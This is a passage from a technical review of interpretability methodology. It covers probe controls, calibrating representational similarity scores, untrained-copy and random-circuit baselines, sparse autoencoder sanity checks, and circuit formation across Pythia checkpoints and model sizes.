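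The control also has to preserve any shortcut available in the experiment, which may be something other than the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would succeed when patched. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position and fits the control probe with the same penalty and data split as the real one. All 50 probes scored higher than this control. The score was the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, and the average margin over the control was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

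### Measuring how much effort a probe needs

Description-length probing measures both the accuracy a probe reaches and how hard that accuracy is to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, present it as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, a probe can compress the message. But Bob needs the probe too, so its complexity adds to the number of bits she must send.

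In the simpler of the two methods, Alice first sends Bob a small block of labels without compression. Both train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the current probe gives to the right answer, so a property that the probe can learn from few examples gets a short code.

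Suppose we send 1,200 yes-or-no labels in blocks that end at items 75, 150, 300, 600 and 1,200. The first 75 labels take one bit each. With a probe on one model, the later blocks might average 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 bits per label, bringing the total to 420 bits. With a probe on another model, they might average 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 bits, bringing the total to 525. The two probes do equally well by the last block, and their final accuracies may be the same, but the second needed more data to reach that level.

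Voita and Titov applied this to the tasks of Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Their other method, which explicitly counts the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that add more bits than they save, gave similar results.

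The evidence for description length comes from same-width layers of one model, so it doesn't show that code lengths are comparable between a narrow sibling and a wide target. In the example with one signal direction and independent noise, a probe on the wider model needs more items to find the same signal, so its code will be longer. The longer code correctly reflects the extra effort of probing, but it isn't evidence that the wider model contains less information about the property.

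### Repairs for differences in width and depth

When two models differ in width, projecting both sets of activations to the same number of dimensions makes the probes equally flexible, but it can also discard the signal. The formula for expected accuracy shows how much the result depends on the projection, again with a signal of s = 1 in both models.

| Model | Dimensions the probe reads | Training items | Expected held-out accuracy |
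|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sibling | 512 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Wide target | 5,120 | 1,200 | 67% |
| Wide target after a random projection | 512 | 1,200 | 55% |
| Wide target after a projection that keeps the whole signal | 512 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Wide target with more data | 5,120 | 12,000 | 80% |

A random projection from 5,120 to 512 dimensions keeps on average a tenth of the signal's squared length but leaves the noise in each remaining dimension as large as before, so the larger model looks far worse than it did without any correction. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, does better if the property accounts for much of the variance, but otherwise it can miss the property altogether. Collecting data in proportion to width avoids the need to reduce dimensions, because accuracy in this example depends only on the ratio of width to number of examples.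 Collecting more data is often expensive, but many interpretability tasks use sentences built from templates, which make additional examples easy to generate.

Regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights, constrains a probe without discarding dimensions. The same penalty constrains two probes unequally if their activations differ in number and scale. It is fairer to standardise the activations, search the same range of penalties in both models and choose by cross-validation within the training data. In the example, this still wouldn't close the gap, because a linear probe becomes the averaging probe under a very strong penalty of this kind. Restricting the rank of the weight matrix, which worked for Hewitt and Liang with 45 parts of speech, doesn't constrain a probe for a yes-or-no property, because that probe already has only one direction.

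Researchers usually compare layers at the same relative depth, pairing layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70M with layer 18 of 36 in the 12B model. But *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that the layer at which a property becomes readable depends on the task as well as the architecture. In small transformers trained to track the nesting of brackets, a probe could read the nesting depth perfectly from the first layer. In transformers trained to track whether a string so far contained an odd or even number of ones, the answer became readable only gradually across layers. It is therefore safer to plot accuracy against relative depth for all layers than to compare one pair.

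Reporting only the best layer favours deeper models. With 200 test items and no signal, the accuracy of a yes-or-no probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of six independent layers would average 54.5%, and the best of 36 would average 57.5%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real gap is smaller, but it still favours the deeper model. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one set of items and reporting its accuracy on another. Or they can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole search each time to learn how high the best layer scores by chance. If several layers reach 100%, the choice between them is arbitrary, and Jiang warns that any later experiment at the "best" layer then depends on how the software breaks ties.

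One such experiment removes the direction that a probe has found and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. When Jiang retrained the probe after removing the direction, it recovered its original accuracy (in one case 0.987 before and 0.988 after), so the activations contained the information more than once. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. Extra copies in a wider model could therefore hide an effect, just as backup heads can. The random comparison also has to come from the same model. In Jiang's networks of width 128, removing more than 32 random directions began to hurt performance on the bracket task. Thirty-two directions are a quarter of the width of those networks but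 only 4% of the width of Pythia-160M.

### A probe for reasoning mode that detected the benchmark

None of these repairs helps if the labels coincide with something else, such as the benchmark each question came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks. They labelled the questions from a logic benchmark as deductive, those from a science quiz as inductive, and those from a test of choosing the better explanation as abductive. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe predicted these labels with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. Memorising the training questions can't explain that result, although the model's width of 5,120 lets a probe fit any labelling of the 600 questions it trains on in each round of cross-validation.

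The better explanation for the probe's 100% accuracy is that each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe could separate them by recognizing the benchmark. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and one offers two answers instead of four. When Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the benchmark, the number of options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to 33.5%, almost exactly chance (33.3%). They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

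The results don't support quite so strong a conclusion. Since the benchmark determines the label, removing every linear trace of the benchmark also removes every linear trace of the label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy wasn't evidence for such representations, but it doesn't show that they are absent. In a further test, which pushed the activations from one supposed mode towards another, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one (p = 0.286). This is a weak null result from a small test.

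A sibling model would not have exposed the problem. A smaller Qwen model can probably also tell a logic puzzle from a science quiz, and the researcher might then take its high score as a replication. If it couldn't, the difference between the models would look like a reasoning ability that emerges with scale. To fix the problem, the data has to include each kind of reasoning in each format, so that a probe for the kind of reasoning cannot succeed by detecting the format.

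### The chance level of similarity scores

Researchers also compare models without choosing a property in advance, by measuring how similarly two models represent the same inputs. They can't compare the vectors number by number, because the widths differ and the order of the dimensions is arbitrary. Similarity scores compare the relations between inputs instead. A widely used one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each dimension of the two models, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

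CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when pairs of inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Neighbour overlap is a simpler score. For each input, one finds the k nearest other inputs in each model and takes the share that the two lists have in common.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can give unrelated representations scores well above zero. If X and Y are the two models' activation tables, each entry of XᵀY measures how one dimension of the first model varies with one dimension of the second. In a finite sample, these entries are small but not exactly zero, even when the representations are unrelated. CKA adds up their squares, and the number of entries is the product of the two widths.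 The resulting chance level is of order d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. For pure Gaussian noise of equal width in both tables, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.33 at width 512 and 0.83 at width 5,120. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than their width allows, so their chance level should be lower, but it still rises with width.

The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. If the two models are unrelated, each list is a random choice of k inputs from the other n − 1, so two lists share k²/(n − 1) inputs on average, and the expected score is

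k / (n − 1).

With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance is just under 0.01 for a model of any size. The researcher can keep the number of neighbours, k, the same across models, but each model's width is already set.

Width also inflates CKA when two models are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for two noisy copies of a shared signal, the measured score approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, no matter how weak the signal is. They also found, using 1,024 images throughout, that in two families of vision models the threshold a score had to pass to count as better than chance rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88). Unlike CKA, representational similarity analysis (which compares how two models rank the distances between inputs) stayed near zero for unrelated data at every width they tried.

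Depth adds a second inflation, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs. For unrelated models, the expected maximum is at most

μ + C σ √(log M),

where μ is the chance level for one pair, σ describes how much scores vary by chance, and C is a constant. Two models with six layers each have 36 pairs and two models with 36 layers each have 1,296, which makes the second term √2 times as large. This is an upper limit and it holds even if the layers are correlated. In practice, correlation makes the inflation smaller than it would be for independent pairs. The same problem arises when someone searches a second training run for the attention head most like a given one.

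### Calibrating similarity scores by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct both inflations by measuring chance directly. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first model's vector for one input meets the second model's vector for another, and compute the score again. The shuffled tables have the same widths and the same spread of values as before, but no relationship between the models remains. After a few hundred shuffles, they take the 95th percentile of the scores, counting the real one among them, as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

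(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose a reference model has a CKA of 0.45 with a small sibling and 0.85 with a large target, and that the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.84. The calibrated scores are then 0.15 and 0.06, and the small model turns out to be the more similar one.

When the result is the maximum score over many pairs of layers, the calibration has to take the maximum as well. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model, recompute the score for every pair and take the maximum, so that they compare the best real pair with the best shuffled pair. In their simulations with random data, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.

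### Which trends with scale survived

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. For each similarity score, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and their similarity to the vision models.

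| Similarity score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, bias-corrected version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of vectors fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap barely changed after calibration, while the trends in the other scores fell by about half or more. Gröger and colleagues say that convergence in CKA "largely disappears", which slightly overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. That correlation is also unstable. The trend in the RV coefficient, which is mathematically identical to CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a smaller set of 48 pairs. The formula for bias-corrected CKA already removes most of the effect of width, but its trend was still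 0.65 before calibration, and much of that probably came from choosing the best pair of layers.

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of score, even though one model in each pair was trained on text and the other on images. Two siblings trained on the same text will easily pass that test. Calibration gives a score a proper zero, so researchers can compare it across model sizes, but a significant score for a sibling is not evidence that the sibling shares any particular mechanism with the target.

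Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the overall geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the two measures behind this conclusion differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. To separate the two differences, they built a global score that ignores exact distances. It is the proportion of links that two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs into one network with the least total length. With the same 204 pairs and the same calibration, this score also rose with capability, and it correlated at 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

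They then made both scores sensitive to distance. Each shared link counts with a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller t is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model has a weight of 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.39 at t = 0.1. At t = 0.1, the local score kept 39.2% of its original value and the global score 34.9%. At t = 0.01 both kept less than 6%. Some loss is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. The more telling result is that the rise with capability also flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

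The evidence on distances is stronger than the evidence for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. That alone would produce some of the close agreement between the two scores. The two studies agree that, in comparisons between siblings, a rise in raw CKA with model size is poor evidence that larger models share more structure, while a rise in neighbour overlap remains after correction for width and depth.

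## Untrained copies of the same model as a baseline

An untrained copy used as a control has the same layers, heads, width and tokenizer as the target model, but its weights are random. Because the width and depth match exactly, a probe has the same number of input dimensions in both models, and a search for the best layer has the same number of layers to choose from.

An untrained copy of a model still carries information about its input. It gives each token a random vector, but the same one every time the token occurs. The average of these vectors over a film review encodes the review's word counts in scrambled form, and a linear probe can learn from it that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The random layers mix the vectors but leave much of this information readable. The probe's score on an untrained copy therefore shows how much of a finding the text and the architecture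 can produce before the model has learned anything.

### What to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists replacing all the weights as one of the options for building a null model, and researchers should report which option they used.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What it means if the finding survives |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture, tokenizer, text | It needs no learning by the model |
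| All transformer blocks (the layers), but not the embeddings | The trained token vectors | It needs nothing that the layers learned |
| One block | All the other blocks | It does not depend on what that block learned |
| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | It does not depend on individual neurons |
| The labels | The trained model and its activations | The probe can memorise, or the search was long enough to succeed by luck |

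Some of these controls are useless for some methods. A linear probe can rotate its boundary along with the activations, so a random rotation doesn't test the probe's result, although it's a good test of a claim about single neurons. Shuffling the labels can reveal memorisation but not information that any network would pass on from its input, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and that information. Partly trained checkpoints have already learned something, so a positive result in one may only show that the mechanism formed early.

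These controls rarely take too much compute to include. None requires retraining the language model, and rotating the activations or resetting one block takes at most one extra pass over the data.

### Probes on untrained copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised copies of the model. The first uses BERT, Google's 2018 language model. For each layer, a linear probe classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the layer's average activation over each sentence. The probes did far better than random guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the same layer of the randomised copies.

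BERT may still represent sentiment. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences leaves 900 for training, and BERT is 768 dimensions wide, so the probe had barely more than one example for each number it had to estimate. The advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. But the experiment does undermine the common inference that a model must have learned a property because a probe beats guessing.

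In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations on 500 sentences. Every layer did well compared with a baseline that always guesses the most frequent tag. Compared with the random copies, only the middle layers did significantly better, and by a much smaller margin. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the identity of each word and survives a pass through random layers. The paper therefore focuses on how much better the trained model does than its random copies.

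The third experiment randomised only the transformer blocks of Pythia-160M and kept the trained embeddings. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a set of names that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled, and were scored by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

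That number makes the result look stronger than it is. The random copies' scores vary so little that even a small lead in R² equals many standard deviations. The random copies also scored lower (0.38) than the embeddings alone (0.45), so a network that passed its embeddings through unchanged would beat them even though its layers computed nothing. To show that the layers work out where places are, a researcher needs a score that beats the embeddings as well as the random copies.

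### A stronger baseline from word associations

The embeddings do so well because they have learned which words occur together, and names from the same region tend to appear near similar words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far such associations go without any network processing the name. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it in a large corpus, and averaged them for names of several words. On the full set of 39,585 places, these vectors reached an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.74 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.87 for Llama-2-7B.

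Barenholtz closed most of the gap between the static vectors and Pythia by using a static vector for each place's Wikipedia article, so places that share a name had different vectors. These vectors scored 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B on the same places but below Llama-2-7B at about 0.90. The networks' advantage over the word vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama.

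The article vectors had an advantage, because Barenholtz specified which place each name meant and the dataset also came from Wikipedia. They still show that fixed associations are enough to reach Pythia's score. Comparing Pythia with an untrained copy can't show this, because randomising all the weights removes those associations along with everything else the model has learned. If Pythia-2.8B beats its untrained copy, we know that training made locations easier to read, but not that the model has anything like a map.

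### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each unit on the list, called a latent, stands for a concept. To check thousands of latents, they have a language model describe each one from texts in which it is active. They then test how well the description predicts where else the latent is active, which gives an automatic interpretability score.

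Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first version had the model's weights from before training. For the second, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

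For each autoencoder, they scored descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. Descriptions of latents can therefore score well even when the transformer has learned nothing, as long as each token has a consistent vector.

The problem was worse in larger models. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for the random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as size increased. They point out that an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between the two. A researcher who compared only the trained 70M and 6.9B models would have seen the score rise and might have concluded that the larger model has clearer concepts, even though the scores of the random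 versions also rise with size.

The choice of random weights also mattered. On several other measures, the versions with resampled weights were closer to the trained model than the version with the original starting weights was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall scale of the weights, and their resampling preserved the trained scale. A researcher who used only the starting weights as a baseline could mistake an effect of scale for an effect of learned content.

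One simple measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. If p_i is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token i, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random versions it stayed low. One latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe but doesn't require the model to understand the text. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

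It is not yet known why random transformers yield such interpretable latents. One possibility is that the token vectors are already sparse combinations of a larger number of features, x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse combination with new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make their input look sparser than it was. They conclude that high average scores are not evidence that autoencoders learn anything from trained models, though the autoencoders may still do so.

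Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B with some of their parts fixed at random values. In the version that did best, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version had an interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so this version could learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, one type of autoencoder reconstructed only 0.58 of the variance in the activations, down from 0.85. The similar interpretability scores are a serious problem for that measure, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

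### When a small sibling hides the artifact

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between untrained copies and small siblings. It tests a method for checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For indirect object identification, the algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence (as in "A and B … A gave it to") or in reverse order. The researcher trains a map that locates this variable in the activations, swaps its value between two sentences, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of correct predictions on new sentences.

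Sutter and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models from 31 to 410 million parameters, using a flexible non-linear map. The trained 31M and 70M models, which couldn't do the task, scored lower than the larger trained models. If those two had been the only controls, the method would have seemed to work. But untrained models of every size, which couldn't do the task either, scored 100% because the map was powerful enough to implement the algorithm itself.

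The lower scores of the small trained models therefore weren't evidence that the algorithm was missing. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of these models bunch together along a few directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract with the map. The two siblings failed the condition of equal exposure because the artifact was less likely to appear in them than in the target.

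The method worked much better with a linear map, which came close to a perfect score in the 410M model only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the map's complexity. Running the method on an untrained copy is a practical way to check whether a particular map is too flexible.

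### Random circuits inside the trained model

Untrained copies are less useful for checking circuits. An untrained network can't do the task, so its logit difference is close to zero with or without its components. The numerator and denominator of the faithfulness fraction are then both close to zero, so the result means little.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, kept the trained model and compared the proposed circuit with random circuits inside it. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached a chosen size. The proposed circuit passed this test if its probability of being more faithful than a random one was significantly above 90%.

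Shi and colleagues examined four circuits that other researchers found in trained transformers, and two that programmers built into a network by hand. The circuits for indirect object identification and for choosing a later year ("greater-than") come from GPT-2 small. The induction circuit and the circuit for completing Python documentation come from smaller transformers. Besides comparing the circuits with random ones, they applied three strict tests.

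| Circuit | Performs as well as the whole model | Removing it leaves no trace of the task | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect object identification | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

Both GPT-2 circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, yet they were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's connections. Beating random circuits isn't enough, because the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object identification circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

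Outperforming a random circuit is easier than it seems, even when the random circuit is very large. Suppose a task needs 30 specific connections, and a random circuit includes each one with 90% probability. If the inclusions are independent, the circuit will contain all 30 only about 4% of the time. A proposed circuit that contains all 30 will usually outperform it, even if the proposed circuit also includes many connections the task doesn't need.

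Random circuits in the same model keep everything that training produced, so comparing a circuit with them can show that its connections matter more than others. This comparison can't show that the mechanism is new at this model size, because it involves only the target model.

### What an untrained copy cannot show

An untrained copy can't replace a smaller sibling when the claim is about scale. A trained 4-billion-parameter model differs from its untrained copy in everything it has learned, including grammar, vocabulary and facts. A trained 0.6-billion-parameter sibling shares much of that general ability, so comparing the two trained models gets closer to what the extra size adds. For the Write circuit in Qwen-3, an untrained copy wouldn't provide a usable comparison because it would get hardly any cases right, and the analysis needs correct cases to trace.

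An untrained copy can't show that a component is specific to one behaviour, because it has no other behaviours to compare. If a probe for planning works in the trained model and fails in the copy, the probe may be detecting planning, but it could also be detecting topic, sentence structure or anything else that training makes easier to decode.

For probes, researchers can combine both controls by making an untrained copy of the sibling as well. Here is an invented example with held-out accuracies:

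| Model | Trained | Untrained copy | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large target | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Small sibling | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The target model scores 0.10 higher than its smaller sibling, but untrained copies of the two models differ by 0.08. Subtracting that difference leaves only 0.02 that may come from what the larger model learned. This correction is rough, particularly when one of the scores is close to its maximum.

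*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the common objection that beating an untrained copy is a low bar. A small p-value against random copies shows that the trained network is unlikely to be just another random network, which nobody doubted. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing a trained model with them shows whether training adds anything beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout provide. To find out which training content matters, the paper compares models trained on children's stories with models trained on code, because both went through the same training procedure.

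Even a finding that beats a random network may be the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both would beat a random network, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Comparisons with more random networks wouldn't distinguish the two circuits, because they would do equally well every time. Setting the components by hand reveals what each circuit is missing. If X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A wrongly predicts 0. The circuit with only B makes the same mistake when the researcher sets A to 1, and only the circuit with both components gets every case right.

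## Earlier checkpoints and training length

Unlike an untrained copy, a checkpoint from partway through the target's training lacks only what the target learned later, so it can help show when a mechanism formed. To use one as a control, a researcher needs to know when circuits usually form and whether the timing depends on model size. In the founding study of this question, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models.

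### Four circuits across training and size

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that small models can learn and that other researchers had already explained in at least one model.

| Task | Example | Right continuation | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 70 |
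| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 200 |

They measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion, using the 154 checkpoints of each. They ranked the connections with a form of attribution patching, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.8.

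Performance rose at similar token counts in models of very different sizes. All models except the 70M model ended at about the same level, and once a model had started to learn a task, its performance on that task rarely fell much. Above a certain size, extra parameters no longer made learning faster. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned indirect object identification fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model. The two largest models have the lowest peak learning rates in the suite, which may have slowed their learning.

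The attention heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on indirect object identification.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4,6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week. Late in training, head 5,9 stopped being the main successor head as head 11,0 took on more of that role. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

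Tigges and colleagues divided the circuit for indirect object identification into three steps to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At each step, they measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type. For example, they compared the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name-movers with that of all earlier heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, where name-movers raise the right name and copy-suppression heads lower the wrong one. The shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models. Only the 160M circuit lacked duplicate-token heads.

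This is good evidence that the same broad algorithm persisted, but with a share of 50%, other processes may also have been involved. Tigges and colleagues also chose the relevant heads afresh at each checkpoint, so the measure shows that some heads of the right type contributed, but it doesn't show that the circuit was made of the same parts.

Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. These correlations are uncertain because Pythia has only six sizes between 70M and 2.8B. With six points, a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, arises by chance about one time in five. Larger models also have many more heads and MLPs that could be included in a circuit, with 1,056 at 2.8B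 compared with 54 at 70M. A larger circuit in the target than in its sibling is therefore not enough alone to show that the target uses a more complicated algorithm.

### Replication and negative control

If a circuit forms within the first few billion tokens at almost every model size, a fully trained smaller sibling has had ample time to form it. A method that doesn't find the circuit there is more likely to have missed it than to have correctly shown that it is absent. Smaller siblings are therefore useful for replicating findings about common circuits like these four, but not as negative controls.

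Even the 70M model, which never learned indirect object identification, may contain parts of the circuit for it, and the model's long training causes other problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did find that several of the 70M model's circuit measures diverged from those of the four larger Pythia models it tested.

An early checkpoint of the target is often a better negative control. Induction heads that form after 2 billion tokens should be absent at step 256, when the model has seen about half a billion. Like an untrained copy, the checkpoint has as many components as the target, so a search has as many chances of a false positive. This control works for scores that researchers can compute at any checkpoint, such as how strongly a head attends to a certain position, but not for circuit discovery. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs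 poorly, are "generally not meaningful".

Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks in one model family and expect that harder tasks might behave differently. A result from the original Pythia paper supports their caution. Biderman and colleagues compared how often terms occurred in the training text with how accurately the models answered questions involving those terms. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation appeared after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. It was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent from the smaller models. For an effect like this, a smaller sibling and an earlier checkpoint could both give null results because neither has the effect.

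### How closely the timing agrees

Larger Pythia models do seem to form some heads a little earlier. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models and ran them on English stories at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

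R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. For each seed and checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head in the model.

The scores began to rise at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation, but scores in the larger models started rising earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. All three trends were statistically significant. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14M model, for example, the strongest 1-back head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

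The advantage of larger models may come partly from taking the maximum over more heads, since the 410M model has 384 and the 14M model has 24. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so a higher peak may not mean that the larger model uses the mechanism more.

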